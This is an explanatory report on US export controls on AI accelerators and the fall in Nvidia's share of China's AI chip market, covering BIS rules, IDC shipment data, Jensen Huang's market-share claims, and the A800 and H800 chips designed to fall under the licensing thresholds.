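# US export controls and the fall in Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market

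## Background: AI accelerators and US export licences

The US chip designer Nvidia supplied 55% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to data from the market research firm IDC reported in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters story published by the Khaleej Times. Many accounts compare this with a claim by Nvidia's own chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company's share was about 95% before US export controls began in 2022, which Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*.

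IDC put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 34% for the first half of 2026, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The US government influences that share indirectly, by requiring export licences for chips above certain technical limits. How much the requirements affect Nvidia depends on what its chips can do and how readily the government grants licences.

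### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run AI models. Companies sell it as a chip, as a card or as part of a server. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To run the model, a computer converts the input into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the products. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel.

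Training builds a model from data. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this many times, often for weeks. Inference is running the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question.

How well a chip does either job depends on its arithmetic speed (how many operations it completes per second), its memory bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with its own memory) and its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other processors). For many buyers, the two bandwidths matter more than arithmetic speed. The example below uses invented round numbers to show why.

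A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. A chatbot writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and for every piece the chip has to fetch all 70 gigabytes from memory. If the memory delivers 3,500 gigabytes per second, each pass takes 20 milliseconds. The pass also requires about 140 billion operations (one multiplication and one addition per parameter), which a chip capable of 1,000 trillion operations per second finishes in 0.14 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would make the answer about twice as fast, while faster arithmetic would hardly help. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users in one pass, so that they all share each fetch of the parameters. But the chip must also fetch a separate record of each user's conversation, and memory often remains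 the bottleneck.

Large-scale training runs into a different limit, the speed of the links between chips. One chip would take far too long, so the work is split among thousands. Suppose one chip would need 1,000 seconds to process a batch of training examples. A thousand chips could share the batch and finish in one second, but they must then pool their results so that they all start the next batch with the same updated parameters. If pooling takes another second, each batch takes 2 seconds. With 4,000 chips, the arithmetic takes only a quarter of a second, but pooling still takes about a second because each chip sends and receives roughly the same amount of data however many chips take part. Using four times as many chips therefore cuts the time per batch only to 1.25 seconds. At that point, doubling the speed of the links would save half a second per batch, compared with an eighth of a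 second from doubling the arithmetic speed. Engineers can overlap some of the pooling with the arithmetic, which reduces the lost time but doesn't eliminate it.

A regulator that caps one of these properties therefore leaves room for a chip that is weak on that measure and strong on the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, as Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, explained in her *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (2022). That test did not include memory bandwidth. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to separate the chips that BIS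 may license for China from those it will normally refuse.

### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government keep a list of controlled goods and require a licence to export them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences, which permit the shipper to send an item to a given destination or buyer. Each entry in the list has a code and describes a class of goods, often by technical limits. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. When asked which definition of AI the agency had used, Thea Kendler, then a senior Commerce Department official, said the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. Chip designers can therefore build products that fall just below those limits, as Nvidia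 has done more than once.

Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, user and intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence to send 3A090 chips to China in its October 2022 rule, and Kendler confirmed that this included Hong Kong. The same rule put weaker chips under a lower entry, which by itself required a licence for Iran, Syria and North Korea but not for China. BIS can also tie the requirement to the buyer. Its Entity List names organisations that are subject to special rules regardless of where a product falls on the main list, and the October 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations. Since November 2023, the requirement for advanced chips has also covered the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reported that BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026,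 after the partial rollback of another rule had put it in doubt.

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, and the chance of approval depends largely on the review policy. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application without presuming refusal, while under a presumption of denial it refuses unless there is a strong reason to grant the licence. In October 2022, BIS adopted a presumption of denial for AI chips bound for China. It kept case-by-case review mainly for chipmaking supplies for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries.

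A licence requirement is not formally a ban, since the exporter can always apply, but the press has mostly ignored the distinction. McGregor (2022) wrote under the headline *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, and Fortune (2025) described Nvidia as barred from selling its leading AI processors to China since 2022. This is a fair description of the effect, because no company can plan production around a licence that it expects the government to refuse. BIS also expects a presumption of denial to deter companies from applying. When it moved some chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it estimated that companies would file 100 more applications a year because they are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. BIS made this estimate for an administrative budget, and it does not measure lost sales.

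By July 2026 the US government had licensed more Chinese buyers for the H200, a powerful Nvidia accelerator, but deliveries remained negligible amid scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

BIS normally changes its requirements by publishing a rule, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company that named products now need a licence. When Nvidia disclosed new restrictions on sales to China and Russia in the summer of 2022, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) explained that BIS may send such a letter where it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach a military user in certain countries, and that it rarely does so. BIS does not publicise these letters, and Kendler would not confirm that the 2022 ones existed. The public learned of them because Nvidia and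 its US rival AMD announced them.

A letter binds only the company that receives it. Computer makers that built servers around the same chips had received no letter, and a question submitted for Kendler's briefing asked what rules applied to them. She replied that the published October rule now applied, and that 21 October 2022 was the last day they could ship such computers to China without a licence. A published rule can take effect nearly as quickly as a letter, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule first and wait for comments. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect the day BIS released it, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later.

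Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but manufacturers in Taiwan, mainly TSMC, make them. The chips can go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, so export controls that stopped at the US border would have little effect on Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under its *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under US control if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or whose major equipment is. Leading chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machines, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

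Whether an item under US export control needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it. For AI chips, the October 2022 rule required a licence when a chip met the limits in 3A090 and the exporter knew it was going to China, by itself or inside a computer. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, told its staff that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that the authorities can infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. BIS has since extended the requirement to destinations worldwide and kept that scope in its newest rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

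The foreign direct product rule can reduce Nvidia's share by restricting its sales to China, but it can also increase that share by restricting Chinese competitors. Kendler pointed out that the rule also covers Chinese chip designs that reach the limits. A Chinese company that wants a factory in Taiwan to make a powerful accelerator for the Chinese market therefore faces the same obstacle as Nvidia.

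### What the government said the controls were for

BIS justified the October 2022 rule on grounds of national security and human rights. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, by making decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate and by running autonomous systems for tasks such as electronic warfare and radar. It said China was also using such computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor and track its own citizens. BIS thought that restricting only military buyers would not be enough, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research and makes it hard to tell where a product will end up.

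Kendler also described a wider aim for the policy. Citing Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, she said that the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage in technologies such as advanced chips, and would now try to keep as large a lead as possible. In the same briefing, she said that BIS had drawn the controls narrowly to minimize disruption to trade. By this account, Nvidia's loss of Chinese customers was a side effect of the policy rather than its purpose.

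Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 because, as Dyos reported, he thought they had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he could still be right. A fall in Nvidia's share cannot settle the dispute over the controls, since it could happen whether China has far less computing power than it wants or has found nearly all it needs elsewhere.

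The official reasoning has since shifted. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the easier review policy by the national security benefits of US leadership in AI, and attached conditions meant to stop sales to China from delaying orders by American customers. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, this time on rented computing. A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips in a third country over the internet without importing any, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions like this.

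### The stages of the controls

- **August 2022:** BIS informs Nvidia by letter that its most advanced accelerators need a licence for China.
- **October 2022:** BIS publishes a general rule and creates the control list entry 3A090.
- **October 2023:** BIS rewrites 3A090 to catch more chips.
- **April 2025:** The US government requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for China.
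- **July 2025:** Nvidia announces that the government has promised to license the H20.
- **August 2025:** The government grants the first H20 licences.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that he will allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** BIS extends the licence requirement to chips for data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

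## Where the 95% and 55% figures come from

IDC's 55% is Nvidia's share of about 4 million cards shipped, Pan and Chen reported in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks* (1 April 2026). Nvidia shipped around 2.2 million cards, Chinese companies together shipped 1.65 million (41%), and AMD shipped roughly 160,000 (4%).

About half of the Chinese cards, around 812,000, came from Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. Nvidia still shipped 2.7 times as many cards as Huawei, its nearest Chinese rival. Alibaba's chip design unit, T-Head, shipped about 265,000. Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, and the chip designer Cambricon shipped around 116,000 each. Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had 5%, 4% and 3% of the Chinese total, or roughly 80,000, 65,000 and 50,000 cards.

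The 95% does not appear in that story. Pan and Chen wrote only that Nvidia had once held a "dominant" share. The news site Tom's Hardware put the two numbers together when it covered the IDC data in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and it called the 95% "claimed". The two figures imply a fall of 40 percentage points only if Nvidia's chief executive and IDC were measuring the same thing.

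Pan and Chen linked the Chinese gains to both governments' policies. US export controls had cut China off from Nvidia's most advanced products, and Beijing was pushing government agencies and companies to adopt domestic chips. The central government had begun a new wave of spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, and many of the computing centres local governments were building came with implicit directives to "buy Chinese". Some accounts of IDC's next report, in October 2026, left out Beijing's role, including TechNode's, which mentioned only US restrictions and growing Chinese shipments. 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, added that Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. IDC's card counts cannot separate the effects of the two governments' policies.

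### IDC's counts for other periods

The October report covered the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its share fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and its share reached 28%. T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

These figures and the 2025 total are enough to estimate Nvidia's shipments in each half of 2025. If 678,000 is 44% below the year before, Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million cards in the first half, which leaves about 1 million of its 2.2 million for the second.

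劉 also reported a breakdown by type of chip, which can be used to calculate the size of the whole market in each half. Shipments of GPUs, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes, fell 26% to 991,000. Shipments of other types, including Huawei's, grew almost 80% to 1.016 million and passed GPUs for the first time. A year earlier, shipments must have been about 1.34 million GPUs and 0.57 million other accelerators, or 1.9 million in all. Nvidia's share was therefore about 64% in the first half of 2025 and 47% in the second. This assumes that IDC counted the same things in both reports and did not revise its 2025 figures in between.

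For earlier years, the press has reported only parts of IDC's releases, and those parts give the share of Chinese vendors rather than Nvidia's. Subtracting that share from 100% gives an upper limit for Nvidia's, since AMD and other foreign companies also sold some cards.

| Period | Cards shipped in China | Chinese vendors' share | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 1.09 million (derived) | no figure | no figure |
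| First half of 2023 | about 500,000 | about 10% | at most 90% |
| First half of 2024 | more than 900,000 | about 20% | at most 80% |
| 2024 | no figure | about 35% | at most 65% |
| First half of 2025 | about 1.9 million (derived) | at most 36% (derived) | about 64% (derived) |
| Second half of 2025 | about 2.1 million (derived) | no figure | about 47% (derived) |
| 2025 | about 4 million | 41% | 55% |
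| First half of 2026 | 2.008 million | at least 47% (derived) | 34% |

The 2022 figure is the least reliable. Asia Times reported an IDC forecast that shipments would rise 22.5% to 1.34 million units in 2023, which implies about 1.09 million in 2022. The article attributed all these units to Chinese chipmakers, but the forecast must have been for the whole market. IDC counted only about half a million cards from all vendors in the first half of 2023, about 10% of them from Chinese brands, according to Tom's Hardware's *China AI Server Market Expected to Quintuple In Size*.

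The figures for the first half of 2024 come from *AI Servers on the Rise*, the equipment seller Router-switch's summary of an IDC release. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025) gave IDC's figure for Chinese vendors' share in the whole of 2024, which was 35%. A rise from about 20% in the first half to 35% for the year would mean that these vendors had well over a third of the market by the end of 2024. Yicai added that their share might exceed 40% in the first half of 2025. According to the derived figures, it did not, and Nvidia kept nearly two-thirds of the market until the middle of that year.

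IDC has also changed its numbers over time. Li Panpan's *IDC*, a report on the Chinese site JW Insights, gave IDC's estimate of the 2022 market for accelerated servers (computers fitted with accelerators) as $6.7 billion. A year later, Zhitongcaijing's *IDC* (2024) reported that IDC put the 2023 market at $9.4 billion, up 104%, so its figure for 2022 must by then have been about $4.6 billion. IDC had either cut its earlier estimate by almost a third or narrowed what it counted. It may have done the same with its card counts, so a difference of a few percentage points between two rows of the table could come from a change in IDC's counting rather than in the market.

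Other analysts' estimates for 2024 agree fairly well with IDC's. The research firm TrendForce put the share of foreign chips in China's AI server market at about 63%, according to SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025). The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia alone at 66%, as 3DTested reported. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* estimated that China added at least 1 million AI chips that year, 70% of them from Nvidia and 30% from Huawei. IDC counted more than 900,000 in the first six months alone, so ChinaTalk probably counted a narrower set. Still, a share of about two-thirds in 2024 is the best-supported number in the series.

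IDC expects total shipments to grow 19% in 2026 and GPU shipments to fall 9%. Since GPU shipments fell 26% in the first half, the forecast implies they will be higher in the second half than a year earlier. Nvidia shipped most of the GPUs in IDC's count, so its shipments may well recover somewhat.

### Huang's 95%, 50% and zero

Jensen Huang gave the 95% figure to reporters in May 2025 at Computex, a trade show in Taiwan. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market "was nearly 95%" before the Biden administration's curbs and was now "only 50%", with Chinese technology making up the rest. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to ‘Best Serve’ Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* quotes these remarks from a published transcript.

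News outlets dated the 95% figure differently. Axios placed it "four years ago", which would be 2021, and Dyos placed it at the start of Joe Biden's presidency in January of that year. Export Compliance Daily's wording could refer to any time up to the first controls in August 2022. Dyos attributed the figure to Huang in the body of his article, but the summary at the top stated the fall from 95% to 50% as fact.

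Huang went further in October 2025, when he said in an interview with the trading firm Citadel Securities that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. SlashGear's *Nvidia's Market Share Plummeted In China* quoted him as saying, "At the moment, we are 100% out of China". *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reported that he repeated the 95% figure in 2026, telling the Associated Press that Nvidia had had "about 95% market share" before the controls.

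In these remarks, Huang did not say whether he meant share of cards, revenue or computing power, or whose count he was using. He was arguing for looser controls each time, and a steeper fall in Nvidia's share strengthens that argument. He presumably knows Nvidia's own sales to China, but calculating its market share also requires an estimate of other companies' sales.

Huang's claims cannot all describe the cards that IDC counts. His figure of 50% is the closest, although IDC's figures imply about 64% for the half-year in which he spoke, and his figure of zero is much further off. IDC's counts imply that Nvidia shipped about 1 million cards in the second half of 2025, and IDC reported another 678,000 in the first half of 2026. If Nvidia shipped nothing from October to December, it would have had to ship the entire million between July and September, then resume in the new year at about two-thirds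 of that half-yearly volume. Huang more likely meant something narrower than IDC's market, such as Nvidia's current sales of its data centre chips to Chinese customers.

The 95% figure is harder to check, because IDC's earliest split between Chinese and foreign vendors is for the first half of 2023, after the controls had begun. Foreign companies then had about 90%, which is compatible with an Nvidia share of 95% in 2021, but also with one of 85%. The electronics supplier ALLPCB put Huawei alone at about 10% of accelerator cards in 2022. If that is right, Nvidia can't have had 95% that year, though a supplier's web page is weak evidence. It seems safe to say that Nvidia dominated the market before the controls, but nobody outside the company has shown that it had 95% of the cards.

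### A million cards in late 2025

The second half of 2025 is the hardest part of IDC's count to explain. Nvidia says it sold almost none of the H20, its main chip for China, after the licence requirement of April 2025. Yet IDC's figures imply about 1 million Nvidia cards between July and December, only about a fifth fewer than in the first half.

Rounding does not remove the problem. If the 44% could be anything from 43.5% to 44.5%, and the 2.2 million anything from 2.15 to 2.25 million, the second-half total is still between about 0.93 and 1.05 million. Huawei's totals also look reasonable when split the same way. It shipped just over 300,000 cards in the first half, so about 500,000 in the second, and then 572,000 in early 2026. If IDC had changed its method between the two reports, Huawei's numbers would probably have jumped too, unless the change affected only Nvidia.

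IDC's count is also higher than other analysts expected. In May 2025, a month after the H20 restriction, TrendForce forecast that foreign chips would fall to around 42% of China's AI server market for the year. IDC's figures for Nvidia and AMD add up to 59%. TrendForce may define the market differently, but the gap is consistent with IDC having counted cards that TrendForce thought would not arrive.

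According to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026), IDC did not specify which Nvidia products made up the 34% in early 2026, or whether the count included the B200 and B300, two of Nvidia's most advanced accelerators. It is also unclear which products made up the million cards in late 2025. They could be weaker models that needed no licence, stock that Nvidia had sold earlier, or chips that reached China outside Nvidia's reported sales, since IDC's published totals are consistent with any of these.

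### Units, revenue and computing power

A share of units counts every card equally. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) made the same point about IDC's figures, which measure neither revenue nor computing capacity. Nvidia's share could fall by one of these measures while holding steady by another.

IDC's data for the first half of 2024 illustrate how much shares of revenue and units can differ. GPU cards made up 80% of the 900,000 cards sold, and servers with GPUs brought in $4.3 billion of the $5 billion market. That is about $6,000 of server sales per GPU card, compared with about $3,900 for each card of another type. Other types of card therefore made up 20% of units but only about 14% of revenue. Nvidia probably had a larger share of revenue than of units, but the data do not separate it from the Chinese vendors that also sell GPUs.

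Nvidia's own accounts show something that a market share hides. In its annual reports, the company gave its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, as follows:

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from China | Part of Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's sales in China nearly tripled in the two years to January 2025, while Chinese vendors' share of cards rose from about 10% to 35%. The market was growing so fast that Nvidia could sell far more and still lose share. The fall from 95% to 50% that Huang describes therefore covers a period when Nvidia's sales in China mostly grew. Its sales elsewhere grew even faster, so China's share of its total sales kept shrinking.

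However, dividing these revenues by IDC's market value does not give Nvidia's revenue share. Nvidia's $10.3 billion for the year to January 2024 exceeds the $9.4 billion IDC gave for all accelerated servers sold in China in 2023. Nvidia's total includes gaming graphics cards and other products, and the company assigned sales to countries by the customer's billing address, which may differ from where the chips ended up.

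Share of computing power would be the most useful measure for judging the controls, because computing power is what the US government says it wants to limit, but IDC does not publish that share. The following illustration compares Nvidia with Huawei alone and shows how much the result depends on which specification is used. It assumes that all 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025 were H20s, each capable of 148 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. It assumes that Huawei's 812,000 cards were either all Ascend 910Bs (320 trillion operations and 1.6 terabytes per second) or all newer Ascend 910Cs (780 trillion and 3.2 terabytes). These are approximate peak specifications, and each company's real mix of cards was certainly more varied.

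| Measure | Nvidia's part if Huawei shipped only 910Bs | Nvidia's part if Huawei shipped only 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cards | 73% | 73% |
| 16-bit speed | 56% | 34% |
| Memory bandwidth | 87% | 77% |

The 56% comes from multiplying Nvidia's 2.2 million cards by 148 trillion operations per second each, which gives about 326 quintillion. The same calculation gives 260 quintillion for Huawei, so Nvidia's share of the total is 56%. Measured by arithmetic speed, Huawei may have supplied more computing power than Nvidia in 2025 with little more than a third as many cards. Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth was larger than the number of cards suggests. An operator running chatbots would give more weight to bandwidth, because memory is often the bottleneck.

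Peak specifications also leave out software and how well thousands of cards work together. IDC has noted that competition is moving from the speed of single chips to the performance of whole systems. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, although Chinese vendors held more than half of the market. This lead suggests that Nvidia offers Chinese developers more than the H20's slow arithmetic.

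The result for speed also depends heavily on the unexplained million cards. If they were as fast as the H200, at about 990 trillion operations per second, and the other 1.2 million were H20s, Nvidia's share of the combined speed would rise from 56% to 82% against the 910B, and from 34% to 65% against the 910C. If the million cards were weaker than the H20, Nvidia's share would be lower than in the table.

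## The 2022 rule and the A800 and H800

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 accelerators to China (including Hong Kong) and Russia. The A100 had been Nvidia's main data centre chip since 2020, and the H100 was its forthcoming successor. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, and any system built around such a chip. Nvidia disclosed the letter in a securities filing five days later, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reproduces much of the text.

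Nvidia's forecast for the quarter, issued two days before the letter, included about $400 million of sales to China that might now need a licence. That was about a tenth of its data centre revenue in the previous quarter. Nvidia said that whether it lost these sales would depend on whether customers accepted alternative products and whether the government granted licences in time.

Nvidia also worried about its own engineering, because it did some of the H100's development in China and now needed a licence to send even samples to its partners there. By 1 September the US government had authorised the exports needed to finish developing the H100. It also let Nvidia support its American A100 customers until March 2023 and fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. Nvidia still needed a licence to sell either chip to Chinese customers.

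Tom's Hardware expected Nvidia to offer Chinese customers the A30, a considerably slower chip. It thought even a cut-down H100 would probably outpace the A100 and so need a licence. The prediction was wrong, because a chip needed a licence only if it matched the A100 in both processing speed and link speed. Nvidia could slow the links without reducing the processing speed.

### The two tests

In its public rule of 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the letter's rough comparison with numbers. Under the new control list entry, 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these tests:

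- Interconnect bandwidth: the chip's transfer rate to and from other chips, added up over all inputs and outputs and in both directions, is "600 Gbyte/s or more".
- Arithmetic speed: the chip's "bit length per operation multiplied by processing performance measured in TOPS" is "4800 or more".

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. The speed test multiplies TOPS by the bit length of the operations, and BIS later named the result total processing performance (TPP). The multiplication makes different number formats comparable, because a chip can typically do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest score counts.

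The rule uses the highest figures the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so BIS does not have to measure any of this itself. The one exception is the "sparse" speed in Nvidia's brochures, which is double the ordinary speed and applies to models in which half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. BIS ignores this figure and uses the ordinary one.

The rule's wording closed off some easy ways around the limits. The bandwidth test applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a manufacturer couldn't comply by slowing the links with software that a customer could change back. The speed test added together the speeds of the different kinds of arithmetic unit on a chip, so a designer couldn't stay under the limit by splitting the work among them. It also covered analogue chips, by treating each of their operations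 as 8 bits long.

The rule had other gaps. The bandwidth test did not cover memory bandwidth, and BIS assessed each chip separately, even inside a computer. A server needed a licence if any one of its chips exceeded the limits, but not if it had eight chips just under them, however fast the eight were together.

### From the A100 to the A800 and H800

Nvidia's datasheet lists the A100's speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, about 4% above the limit. The chip has 12 links to other chips, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), for a total of 600 GB/s. The A100 therefore narrowly met both tests.

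Nvidia responded with the A800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but slower links to other chips. Its speed score of 4,992 is above the rule's threshold. Its links carry 400 GB/s and its connection to the host computer adds about 64 GB/s, which keeps the total below the bandwidth threshold. A chip had to reach both thresholds to be controlled, so the A800 needed no licence for China.

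Reuters noticed Chinese computer sellers advertising the A800 and confirmed the chip's existence on 7 November 2022, a month after the rule. According to *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022), at least two big Chinese server makers, Inspur and H3C, offered it, one of them in a product whose promotional material had previously named the A100. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. The company would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department.

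Nvidia also told Reuters that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. The company must have started work on the chip before the October rule or, at the latest, within weeks of it, which is far too little time to design a new processor. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, thought the chip looked like a repackaged A100. Nvidia already knew from the August letter that the government cared about the combination of a chip's speed and its links to other chips, so it didn't need to wait for the exact thresholds.

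In March 2023 Nvidia announced that it had done the same with the H100, creating the H800. This was a much bigger upgrade for Chinese customers, because the H100 was about three times as fast as the A100.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Speed test (limit 4,800) | Links between chips (limit 600 GB/s) | Memory bandwidth | Licence for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | about 2,000 GB/s | yes |
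| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | about 2,000 GB/s | no |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | yes |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | no |

These figures are for the versions used in servers with eight linked chips. The H800's processing speed was more than three times the rule's limit, but the rule did not restrict the chip because its links to other chips were too slow.

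Nvidia made one other large cut to the H800, reducing its speed on 64-bit numbers from 34 trillion operations per second to about 1 trillion. Scientific simulations, including those of weapons, often need numbers this long, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia may have made the cut because of another part of the October rule, which required a licence for chips bound for a Chinese supercomputer even if they fell below the 3A090 limits. Kendler described such supercomputers as capable of at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second within a specified physical volume.

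### What the slower links cost a buyer

Buyers who used the A800 to run trained models lost little compared with the A100. The two chips had the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and a model that fits on one chip doesn't use the links between chips. A larger model has to be spread over several chips, which exchange results for every piece of text it produces, but memory often remains the bottleneck.

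Training suffered more. Engineers often divide each layer of a large model among the eight chips in a server, a method called tensor parallelism. The chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can begin, so they exchange data many times in every training step and may have to wait for it.

Suppose a server of A100s spends 80 milliseconds of each step on arithmetic and 20 waiting for data from other chips in the server. With A800s, whose links are a third slower, the wait grows to 30 milliseconds and the step takes 10% longer. If a server of H100s started with the same split, switching to H800s would lengthen the wait to 45 milliseconds and make the step 25% longer. These timings are invented, but the slowdowns are in line with an estimate experts gave Reuters in May 2023, that the chips available in China could take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks.

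A Chinese company buying chips in 2023 would have compared the H800 with the A100s it was replacing rather than with the H100. In the example, a server of H800s would do the A100s' 80 milliseconds of arithmetic in about 25, wait 30 for data and finish the step in 55. The company would train its model almost twice as fast as with A100s, which the US government had stopped it from buying. The Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that H800s would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, though it did not say how much of this came from other changes to its systems.

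Lam called the A800 a clear downgrade for a data centre in which thousands of chips work together. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* that all the major chip companies had built links between chips or were working on them. Both were right that these links matter, but Nvidia slowed only the links within each server. A separate network, usually much slower, carries data between servers, and the change to the chip did not affect it. Training runs that depend more on traffic between servers therefore lose less from the A800's slower links.

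The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading American models of the time.

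DeepSeek used software to work around the H800's slow links between chips. Its engineers later wrote that they had avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's limited bandwidth made it inefficient. The model consists of many specialised parts, and they restricted each piece of text to parts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between servers. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage communication, which left fewer for the model's arithmetic. H100s would probably have needed some of the same measures, since the network between servers was even slower than the H800's links. DeepSeek measured the network at 50 GB/s per chip in each direction, compared with 160 GB/s for the links.

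The slower links created extra engineering work for DeepSeek and reduced efficiency somewhat, but the company still trained a competitive model. Other developers may have had more difficulty, because few companies can rewrite their training software as thoroughly as DeepSeek did.

### How the A800 and H800 sold

Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended on 30 October 2022 were the first sign that the controls would cost it little. The company wrote in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* that the restrictions had reduced revenue, but that sales of alternative products in China had "largely offset" the decline. Its data centre revenue rose from $3.81 billion to $3.83 billion.

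The same document reports that Nvidia took a charge of $702 million for excess stock and purchase commitments, largely because of lower data centre demand in China. Some of this could be due to the controls, since the company had made or ordered A100s that it could no longer sell to Chinese customers. But China was also under Covid lockdowns, which Nvidia said had hurt its sales there that year. The fall in its total Chinese revenue in the year to January 2023 is therefore poor evidence of how much the rule cost the company, especially since gaming cards sold badly everywhere.

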